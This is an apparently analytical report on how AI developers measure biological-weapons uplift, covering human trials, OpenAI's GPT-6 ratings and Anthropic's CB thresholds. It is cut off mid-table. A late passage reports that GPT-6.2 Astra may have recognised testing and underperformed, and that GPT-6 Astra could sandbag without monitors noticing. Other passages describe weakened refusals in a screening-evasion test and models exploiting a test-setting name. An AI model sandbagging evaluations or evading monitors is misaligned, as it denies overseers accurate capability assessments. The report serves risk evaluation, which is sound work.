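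After adjusting for variation, Zhang and colleagues estimate that models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but they label the interval as an odds ratio. An odds ratio compares the odds of success in each group, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5, which is still a large gain, although people with models got more than four in five answers wrong.

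| Test | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 | 31.0% |
| A biology programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 | – |
| Long virology exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 | – |

The VCT has the highest ratio in the table, but the gain in points was larger on the human pathogen test. The VCT's ratio is high partly because SecureBio left out questions that a web search could answer, so people with only the internet were bound to do badly. The result shows how much models add when searching fails, which may be more than they add to the average problem a novice would face. Most of the people answering these questions also earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they may have tried less hard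 than a determined attacker.

The models gave no measurable advantage on the long virology exercise. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this changed the task from finding the right source to reading it. If so, giving the comparison group a single document was enough to remove the uplift. The evidence is weak, since only about 15 people attempted the exercise and their instructions accidentally left out a required part. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

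Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. The exception was the molecular biology test, where novices scored 25.3% and experts 32.5%. These comparisons favour the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. They show that a novice with a model and plenty of time can answer difficult questions better than an expert with little time, but not that the novice has acquired the expert's skill.

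On most tests, the best model alone beat the novices who were using models. On the molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some participants apparently rejected good answers. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

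The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, but this is poor evidence that the safeguards failed. The figure comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, and someone who met a refusal might not have mentioned it. The same analysis also recorded model refusals for 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no model.

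### Defining material uplift in advance

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues propose that evaluators decide before a trial begins who counts as a non-expert, which threats are in scope, and how much improvement counts as material. They call these rules Threshold Exceedance Criteria.

For biology, a non-expert must have completed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics, but not a biology degree. Gupta and colleagues argue that people with less training could not act on a model's advice, and that people with more can already plan an attack without it. A comparison group with the same qualifications would control for what participants already know, so their further worry that including more skilled people would exaggerate the uplift seems misplaced. Ruling out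 people with a biology degree also excludes graduates with no laboratory experience, whom OpenAI's High threshold appears to cover. Several of the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions would probably not have met the course requirement.

The threats in scope are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear exercise, participants planned only the theft and transport of material. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts much higher, at thousands of casualties. The plans must also cover the main stages of an attack, so explaining one scientific step well is not enough for a model to meet the criteria.

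To estimate uplift, Gupta and colleagues divided participants into three groups. One group wrote plans with only the internet, a second had the model from the start, and a third wrote plans without the model and then revised them with it on a second day. The first day lasted six hours and the second lasted four. Generative uplift is how much better people do when they create a plan with the model than without it. Revisionist uplift is how much a plan improves when people use the model to revise it. No group revised its plans with only the internet, so some of the revisionist uplift could come from the extra time.

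Experts scored the plans on technical quality and estimated their chances of success without knowing which ones had involved the model. Uplift counted as material only if at least one measure increased in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. Each increase had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the measure's range, or ten points on a scale from 0 to 100.

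More than 500 people took part, including 139 in biology. The experts also rated the quality of the model's instruction and estimated each plan's chance of delivering a weapon or, for nuclear plans, the material.

| Type of threat | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivery | Cut-off for that chance | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
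| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

Model-assisted plans earned expert-equivalent ratings for instruction in all four fields, but material uplift was confirmed only in the radiological field. It was not confirmed in chemistry, although the model's instruction received almost the same ratings there. An expert-level explanation produces little uplift if people can reach a similar standard without it. A rating of the model's output cannot be used to detect this, because it includes no comparison with people who used other sources.

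Gupta and colleagues describe the model before release. Amazon then trained it further on the problems they had found and updated its content filters. When retested, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### The same results under different rules

Whether a gain counts as large enough depends on the choice of cut-off. On OpenAI's scale from 1 to 10, the experts' gain of 0.88 in 2024 was 9.8% of the nine-point range, just short of the 10% that Gupta and colleagues require. The overall gain of about 12 points in Zhang and colleagues' study would pass. So would the 38-point gain with Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's planning trial, if its scores ran from 0 to 100%, although the ratio of 2.53 was within the limit Anthropic considered acceptable. All these results would still need to be statistically significant, and a point on one scale need not represent the same ability as a point on another.

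Hong and colleagues could rule out a ten-point gain on the core tasks, so the laboratory trial would also reassure a developer with a ten-point threshold, but not one whose threshold was a doubling.

Gupta and colleagues based their cut-offs for the chance of delivery on a database of known plots, in which attackers used an agent in 23 of 89 biological cases (26%) and 3 of 42 radiological ones (7%). The radiological plans, at 23%, exceeded their cut-off but would have fallen short of the biological one. The biological plans would have just reached the radiological cut-off. The cut-off is therefore more permissive in fields where past attackers succeeded more often, which is a questionable way to decide where a model needs safeguards.

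The result also depended on which experts judged the plans. Specialists in the science put the biological plans' average chance of causing mass casualties at 2.6%, while specialists in terrorism and security put it at 19.6%. The cut-off was 4%, and the rule used the lower estimate, so biology did not meet this criterion. Both figures are estimates rather than observed success rates, since nobody carried out any of the plans.

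Fixing the rules in advance prevents evaluators from choosing a favourable cut-off after seeing the results, but the cut-off may still be wrong. Gupta and colleagues chose a strict rule, which requires both generative and revisionist uplift. They report that in at least one field, the two results differed significantly in opposite directions. Under their rule, a measure with such a result could never count as material uplift, yet a real attacker could use the model in whichever way worked better.

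OpenAI warned in 2024 that ordinary statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, whereas in this field missing a real danger may do far more harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes the same argument and recommends trials with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. It also recommends lenient corrections for multiple comparisons and publishing P values both with and without correction. Gupta and colleagues' rule instead combines a strict correction with several other requirements, which makes their positive radiological finding more credible and their negative biological finding less reassuring.

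*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot trial from Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues against formal yes-or-no tests of uplift because people differ too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. It recommends describing how models change people's behaviour instead, and says that regulators and designers do not currently need a single unambiguous answer. Such descriptions can help explain why people fail, but a developer that has promised stronger safeguards above a threshold must still decide whether its model has reached it, even if the evidence is unclear.

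In all three trials, participants without the tested models could not use any other AI, so the trials did not measure what a new release adds for someone who already has an older model.

### Why written gains can exceed laboratory gains

Zhang and colleagues tested models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial but found a much higher ratio. It was about 3.5 on the computer-based tasks, compared with the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task. Differences in participants and measures may explain part of the gap, but there are also other reasons to expect it.

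On a written task, the model can produce most of the answer, so someone who understands little can still submit a correct one. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with access to models were longer and often seemed to contain text the models had written. In a laboratory, the person still has to carry out the model's advice by hand.

The comparison group also has more ways to improve in a laboratory. Participants in the written study who had no model made little progress however long they worked on a question. The laboratory participants had eight weeks to watch videos, try a method and try again when it failed. A model adds less when people can learn from their own mistakes, so the same quality of advice may produce a smaller ratio.

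When participants in the computer-based study had models and said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Mistakes also do more harm in an experiment than on a test, because a wrong choice early on can ruin everything that follows. Planning trials can hide this problem. Gupta and colleagues told their experts to assume, when scoring each stage of a plan, that all the earlier stages had succeeded.

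None of this proves that laboratory uplift is small. If newer models give better advice than those in the laboratory trial did, some of the gain on written tasks should carry over to laboratory work.

### Which kind of uplift the thresholds describe

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's 2025 threshold both refer to making weapons, not to test scores or written plans. Gupta and colleagues compared five companies' policies and found that only Amazon explicitly asks whether a model lets a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon.

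A laboratory trial is therefore closer to what the thresholds describe. Scale AI similarly notes of the computer-based study that people would still have to turn the knowledge into action. Written planning trials can give more direct evidence about acquiring materials or organising an attack, which laboratory trials usually leave out. They matter more if help with a single stage is enough to cross a threshold, as an appendix to Anthropic's 2025 policy seemed to allow.

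Written trials, like tests of biological knowledge, are better at ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold than at showing that it has. OpenAI's 2024 trial was too small to rule this out for novices, and its students used a model that could refuse their requests. Gupta and colleagues' biological result comes from a much larger trial, but it covers only one unnamed model and relies on a rule that could miss uplift useful to an attacker.

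## GPT-6 models rated High and below Critical

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released three sets of models from its GPT-6 family and rated them all High in biology but below Critical. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, GPT-Rosalind-6 (a version of Astra for life scientists) on 30 October, and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The High ratings depend mostly on written tests. Judging that the models are below Critical is harder, because that threshold concerns experts, novel threats and laboratory work without human help, and OpenAI is still developing ways to measure these.

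### The four tests for High

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it believes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning to work in a laboratory, especially the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting involved. It therefore runs four tests of those skills and compares each score with an indicative threshold based on human experts' scores.

| Test | What the model must do | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
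|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (322 questions) | Pick out every correct statement about a virology experiment | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers (108 questions) | Explain how to fix a published procedure that contains a serious error | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | Choose answers that people usually learn only from experience or from colleagues | 80%, the consensus of experts | 63.3% | 90.0% |
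| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | Find the mistake in a procedure that is not available online | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests once OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. It had done the same with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, also as a precaution. More than a year later, a High rating still does not mean that anyone has observed a novice succeed with the model's help.

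On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI compares the model with the consensus of experts, which is a stricter standard than the 80th percentile it uses on the other three tests. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% on the tacit-knowledge test, so Astra would have just passed by the 80th-percentile standard without any adjustment. The threshold for TroubleshootingBench comes from only 12 people, so two or three of them largely determine it.

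OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models may have saturated them. One of the two remaining tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), has been easy for leading models to pass since late 2024. Astra failed the other, ProtocolQA. Scores on ProtocolQA have hardly moved since o3 took it in April 2025, although models improved a great deal on the VCT over the same period. Models may still lack some skill that ProtocolQA measures, or flaws in its questions may be holding scores down.

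### How refusals hide ability

A refusal scores no points, even when the model could have answered correctly. Comparing GPT-Rosalind-6 with Astra can show how large this effect is. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the two have the same weights, and that OpenAI used no new training data or further fine-tuning for Rosalind-6. They differ in which questions they will answer and who may use them. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more when the company flags a user as high-risk, and Rosalind-6 presumably uses a similar control to refuse less.

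Infobae reports results for both on a test of biological risk knowledge that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific. This is evidently the same 60-question tacit-knowledge test described above, because Astra's score and the threshold are the same.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Correct, with no credit for refusals | 63.3% (38 of 60) | 78.3% (47 of 60) |
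| Correct, with refusals counted as correct | 90.0% (54 of 60) | 85.0% (51 of 60) |
| Indicative threshold | 80% (48 of 60) | 80% (48 of 60) |

Astra and Rosalind-6 have identical weights, so the nine extra questions Rosalind-6 got right almost certainly don't reflect greater knowledge. From the unadjusted scores alone, Astra would seem to be well below the threshold and Rosalind-6 one question short of it.

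To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI calculates a score that counts refusals as correct answers, along with safe completions, in which the model responds but leaves out the dangerous part. It finds both using what it calls probes. The result is an upper limit on what the model could have scored, because it would probably have got some of those questions wrong.

OpenAI reports an adjusted score of 85.0% for Rosalind-6, which is lower than the 87.7% sum of its accuracy and refusal rate. This is probably because OpenAI asks each question 32 times and marks the most common answer. If a model refuses a question five times and answers it correctly the other 27, the refusals raise the refusal rate but don't add to the adjusted score, because the question already counts as correct. The refusal rates support this explanation, because 9.4% of 60 questions is not a whole number, which suggests that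 OpenAI averages the rate over repeated attempts.

The two products' results give a better estimate together than separately. Rosalind-6 answered 47 questions, so the shared model can answer at least that many. If the probes caught every refusal, it can answer at most about 51. Its true score is therefore probably between 78% and 85%, and it would reach the threshold by answering just one of the four disputed questions.

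The adjusted score is useful for deciding whether a model might have crossed a threshold, but not for measuring how much more capable it is than earlier models. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so a developer can raise the score by making its model more cautious. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra refused more often on some tests than earlier models did, and attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to safety training.

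SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 40 questions in 100 and answers 36 of the rest correctly, SecureBio's method gives 60% and OpenAI's gives 76%. SecureBio's figure is an estimate, while OpenAI's is an upper limit, so scores from different companies or testers can't be compared without checking how each handled refusals. Testing a version of the model without refusal training avoids this problem, and OpenAI does this in its tests for Critical.

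### Equal capability, different access

OpenAI rated Rosalind-6 High, like Astra. It exceeded three of its four High thresholds after the adjustment, and the one it missed was presumably ProtocolQA again. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists the same tests under slightly different names. Capability ratings don't account for safeguards, so two products with the same weights should always receive the same rating.

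OpenAI limits the remaining risk differently for each model. Anyone who pays for the right plan can use Astra, so OpenAI relies on refusals, classifiers and monitoring to stop the few who would misuse it. Rosalind-6 refuses fewer requests, so OpenAI restricts who can use it. According to Infobae, an organisation must show that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and proper governance and access controls. Private organisations also go through business verification and compliance checks. Government bodies have a separate route, limited to approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

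Customers must restrict the model to authorised users, and a qualified person must review its output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision. The model still refuses requests to make biological weapons and is more cautious than its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which refused only 1.8% of the questions on the biological risk test.

OpenAI argued for this kind of access in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published in May 2026. It wants advanced AI to give an advantage to people who prevent and detect biological threats, and those people need to ask many questions that a public model refuses. The arrangement is sensible if the vetting works, because it reduces the number of malicious users and gives legitimate ones a better tool. But vetting an organisation does not vet every employee, and an attacker who stole an account would get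 the more permissive model.

Rosalind-6 is also clearly more helpful than version 5.5, but its rating is unchanged. Its score rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in genomic data analysis, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks supplied by working scientists. These are OpenAI's own results, and the genomics test used a different set-up from the one customers have. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the older model had received extra training on top of GPT-5.5. Rosalind-6 had none and still did much better, so general progress in AI was enough to produce a large gain in biology.

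These gains could have changed the rating only by taking the model to Critical. High now covers everything from meaningfully helping a novice with a known threat to helping an expert almost enough to reach Critical.

### Preliminary scores for Critical

A model can reach Critical either by helping an expert create a highly dangerous novel threat or by carrying out the whole process of creating a threat without human help. OpenAI gives scores that would suggest a model is approaching this level, but calls them preliminary. It set these scores for four tests, three of them new, with advice from outside experts, and surveyed 14 of those experts about the new tests.

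| Test | What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function | How single changes to a human protein affect what it does | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | How well proteins from existing bat viruses allow entry into cells with different mammals' receptors | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
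| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations will appear as a virus of bacteria evolves | 9.40 (lower is better) | – | 12.58 |

OpenAI ran three of the tests on both the ordinary model and a version trained to help without refusing, and the table shows the better result for each test. The two versions scored similarly, so refusals do not seem to explain the low scores.

Each test has its own scale. The first measures how well the model ranks the variants, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. The second measures how much of the variation in the results the model accounts for. The last measures how low a probability the model assigned to the mutations that actually occurred. If that score is an average in natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at the threshold would have assigned those mutations about 24 times the probability that Astra did.

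Astra is closest to the threshold on the first test. A simple method based on ESM-2, a free protein model, scores 0.288, and Astra's score is about three-quarters of the way from there to the threshold of 0.600. But Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. On the other three tests, Astra is far below the threshold.

OpenAI does not say how many of the four thresholds a model would have to cross to be rated Critical, or whether crossing all of them would be enough. The tests also cover only part of the definition. OpenAI names two obstacles to creating novel threats, thinking of new ideas and designing new pathogens, and all four tests concern prediction related to design. None of them measures uplift, because none includes an expert working with the model, and none involves carrying out laboratory work.

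The argument for using these prediction tests is that prediction should be easier than designing something new. For SHP2, OpenAI gave the model measurements for about half of the variants and asked it to predict the rest. OpenAI reasons that a model that does badly at this constrained task probably cannot handle an open-ended design problem. This is a fair argument about a model working alone, but it is less convincing about an expert, who might use specialised software for the predictions and ask the language model for help running it.

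There is evidence that GPT-6 models can give that kind of help. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, an AI agent recreates published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. The version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports this result alongside its tests for Critical but gives no threshold for it.

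The two tests that OpenAI retired with Astra show how such measures can go wrong. In one, the model had to decide which of five similar proteins would bind a target. OpenAI did not tell it that only one would, but some unfinished versions of the model inferred this from the name of a setting in the test software. In the other, the model designed DNA sequences and a second AI model predicted how well they would work, so a high score could have meant that the first model had learned the second model's errors.

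### Evidence on novel threats

GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated High and below Critical. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model is the best in the world for scientists. It scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work at a computer terminal. But thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its scores on the tests for High fell slightly and that it made only small progress on the tests for Critical.

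The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI uses to assess High and Critical from "additional informational assessments". OpenAI also ran several newer studies and describes three of them as exploratory: Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench and a simulation of laboratory work.

Bio-Probe is OpenAI's name for the test mentioned earlier, in which a model predicts 21 unpublished experimental results. A model that was good at this could save an expert many failed experiments. But someone else supplies the hypotheses, so the test does not measure whether the model could think of a dangerous idea. The test is also small. If each result allowed one yes-or-no prediction and a model got 15 of the 21 right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 86%, so the score would be barely distinguishable from guessing.

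EUREKA-Bench comes closer to measuring creativity. According to OpenAI's description, which Turner quotes, the model has to invent and build a method for a prediction task, such as estimating a protein's stability. OpenAI scores the method's accuracy and novelty separately so that a model can't score well by being original but wrong. The company hopes this will reveal progress towards dangerous research that is hard to foresee. However, the inventions are computer methods for harmless problems, and skill at creating them may not carry over to inventing biological threats.

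OpenAI tested that more directly by having two leading experts in pandemic science question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The experts tried to draw out sensitive information about existing and new threats, and concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It struggled to combine known ideas into anything creative or new.

This is the most relevant evidence that the model is below Critical, but the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge who was looking for ideas. The Critical threshold concerns help to an expert, who could supply detailed ideas and ask the model to improve them. Experts who used the model that way might have reached a different verdict. OpenAI had good reason not to publish the details, since they could draw attention to harmful ideas, but this means outsiders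 cannot check how thoroughly the experts tested the model.

OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models can design new protein shapes and sequences with only reasoning and ordinary code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. Astra had scored 0.0% on the retired protein-binding test, which required choosing the one binder among five near-identical proteins. Designing a binder is a different task, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a zero on one test as proof that a model lacks a broader ability.

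Designing a protein that binds is still far from developing a highly dangerous threat. A binding protein may be harmless, and a pathogen depends on many proteins working together in a living host. OpenAI's researchers guided the designs, and specialised models helped supply sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the result can't be credited to GPT-6.2 alone. For a threshold about uplift to experts, the most important measure is how much better the researchers did than they could have done without GPT-6.2.

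The work suggests that GPT-6 could help more people attempt difficult biology. OpenAI notes that using and coordinating specialised biology models takes substantial expertise, whereas its own models respond to instructions in plain language.

### Laboratory work without human help

The other half of the Critical definition covers models that can do the whole job themselves. None of the four tests with preliminary scores measures this ability. Sequitur Research, an outside firm, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 could carry out.

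The project, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory, was to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check the results. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance once it started. thezvi reports that Sequitur found large improvements, while OpenAI's own tests did not.

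This matches the threshold's wording most closely, but it leaves out much of what makes laboratory work hard. A simulation can include only the failures its designers thought of, and the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed at physical tasks that seemed simple when described. Sequitur also assumed a well-equipped, advanced facility, which few attackers could use unnoticed. The organisms were harmless, so the study doesn't show that the model could make a regulated or novel threat.

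These limits make a good result hard to interpret, and OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for this study, so even a large improvement could not count as crossing one. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but it means that no result on OpenAI's published tests would currently trigger a Critical rating for autonomous laboratory work. The company would have to rely on the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group.

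thezvi offers another explanation for the mixed results, which is that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested and did not try its best. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra. It had also found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing, in experiments where researchers pushed the model to evade them. So the ability probably exists. There is little evidence that the model used it in the biology tests, though, and a model that was hiding its knowledge of biology would be unlikely to score higher than its predecessor on the VCT, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. Tests that measure different skills often disagree. thezvi himself doubts that the new models are Critical in biology, but is not confident that they aren't.

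### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra independently, receiving access on 26 October and delivering its final report on 13 November, four days before the public launch. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose its own methods. It tested variants with and without different layers of safeguards, which let it examine the model's ability and OpenAI's safeguards separately.

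SecureBio found mixed changes in capability but no clear jump, which supports OpenAI's decision to leave the rating at High. On ReproBAIT, the version without safeguards reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task, so it sometimes beat the tools it was recreating. On a test of whether an agent can evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, it scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

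Small differences in score are hard to interpret because test conditions can matter as much as the model. In October, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on SecureBio's World Class Biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%. According to Infobae, the original run allowed web searches, while the comparison models were tested without them.

SecureBio's more important finding was that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in the screening-evasion test. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. Earlier models refused every request in the test even when SecureBio switched off the classifiers. The Astra variant sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, but SecureBio pointed out that a user might be able to apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

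After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the classifiers off. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in a backup safeguard and did not expose the product that the public would have used. It still mattered because an attacker may get past a classifier, and a developer may switch classifiers off for trusted customers.

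The episode is a good reason to test each layer separately. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have seen a 100% refusal rate and missed the fault. But OpenAI fixed the fault after learning which test the model had failed, so a perfect score on a repeat of that test is weaker evidence of how the model handles other kinds of dangerous request.

Refusals can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of 542 prompts in three tiers, from topics nobody should get help with to ordinary biology anyone should be able to ask about. It reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models' results were stable between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model's answer rate on harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. A measurement of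 safeguards can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if the model's weights haven't changed and its capability rating still holds.

### The framework in 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have changed its biological thresholds in 2026. The Astra card still uses the definitions of High and Critical from April 2025. OpenAI did change the evidence it uses to apply them, particularly by adding new tests for Critical, and it expects to revise the tests' methods and thresholds again.

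OpenAI is also "beginning to prepare for crossing our Critical threshold" and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards, according to a passage thezvi quotes from the GPT-6.2 card. thezvi takes this to refer to biology, which is plausible because OpenAI's models had already reached Critical in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's response to a possible Critical rating in cybersecurity gives some idea of what it would do after one in biology. When it decided that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it applied safeguards to the model's use inside the company as well as outside. It encrypted the model's weights, monitored everything the model did with tools, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. It then released Astra to the public with stronger protections against misuse. A Critical rating in biology would therefore not necessarily prevent a model's release, but OpenAI would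 first have to specify safeguards adequate for a model that could help an expert create a new kind of weapon.

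## Claude models above Anthropic's first threshold and below its second

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, which roughly correspond to OpenAI's High and Critical. In 2026 it treated its leading Claude models as having reached CB-1 but judged them to be below CB-2. The CB-2 judgement was hardest for Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that it did not cross CB-2, whose definition the company had changed two weeks earlier.

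### The two thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, defines CB-1 as the point where a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to acquire and deploy non-novel chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-1 succeeds CBRN-3. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached that earlier threshold.

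A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons. With the model, a well-resourced team could do the whole job, from designing an agent to deploying it, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain the main terms:

| Term | Meaning |
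|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| Well-resourced team | For example, a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities |
| Otherwise | For example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Small number | For example, hundreds |

Because the 2023 baseline is fixed, gains from successive models count together.

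CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. If a team already includes one, a model that lets the team finish in half the time has not reached CB-2, however dangerous that might be. OpenAI's Critical level could more easily cover this kind of help, because it includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat.

At CB-1, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the safeguards it introduced with Opus 4. At CB-2, it plans to extend protections of that strength to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most likely threats. It also recommends a tougher standard for the whole industry, under which a developer with a CB-2 model should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal it. Meeting that standard would probably require security at about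 Level 4 on RAND's scale, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting it unilaterally.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safety levels

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied each threshold to a set of required safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that system with arguments about risk, and Anthropic used biology to explain one of its reasons for the change. The company had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act. Instead, it was in a "zone of ambiguity". Claude models passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those test results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported the laboratory trial with 153 novices, but considered its results ambiguous.

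Anthropic's doubts justified safeguards on its own models but made a weak case for action by anyone else. Anthropic said it also rewrote its policy because governments had moved slowly on AI safety and because a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels. RAND, for example, considers its top security level "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would undermine the policy's intent.

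Under the new system, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each one, it must explain how its models' capabilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to each other, assess the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic found lists of controls too rigid for future models, so it now prefers to specify the argument a developer should be able to make. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

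A written argument suits biology, where no single test is decisive. But version 3.4 omits the 2025 rule that made Anthropic treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever this was in doubt. Anthropic must now say whether it believes that a model has crossed, and "probably not" is an acceptable answer, though it would not have been enough under the old rule.

The policy also requires less outside review for biology than for AI research. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and its public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Crossing CB-2 does not trigger a review, but since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request one.

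### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8

Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026, was the first model at the top of Anthropic's range to be assessed under the new system. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the results, describes CB-1 as "likely crossed", because the model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic judged the model below CB-2 because it was weak in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses.

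In May, Anthropic used that result to judge Claude Opus 4.8. It reasoned that Opus 4.8 was weaker overall than Mythos Preview and so did not need new trials with people, and it ran only automated tests. Skipping the trials is reasonable if the newer model is weaker in every way that matters, but Opus 4.8 did better on parts of two tests. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects to the decision, both for that reason and because Anthropic had just changed the definition of CB-2.

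Anthropic could not use the same shortcut for Mythos 5, which was its most capable model yet. It released the model in two forms with identical weights. Claude Fable 5 is for the public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners.

### Tests for known weapons

The automated tests for CB-1 did not show that Mythos 5 was more dangerous than its predecessors. The Opus 4.8 scores below are the ones Anthropic first published, before it made very small corrections.

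| Test | Score Anthropic considers notable | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
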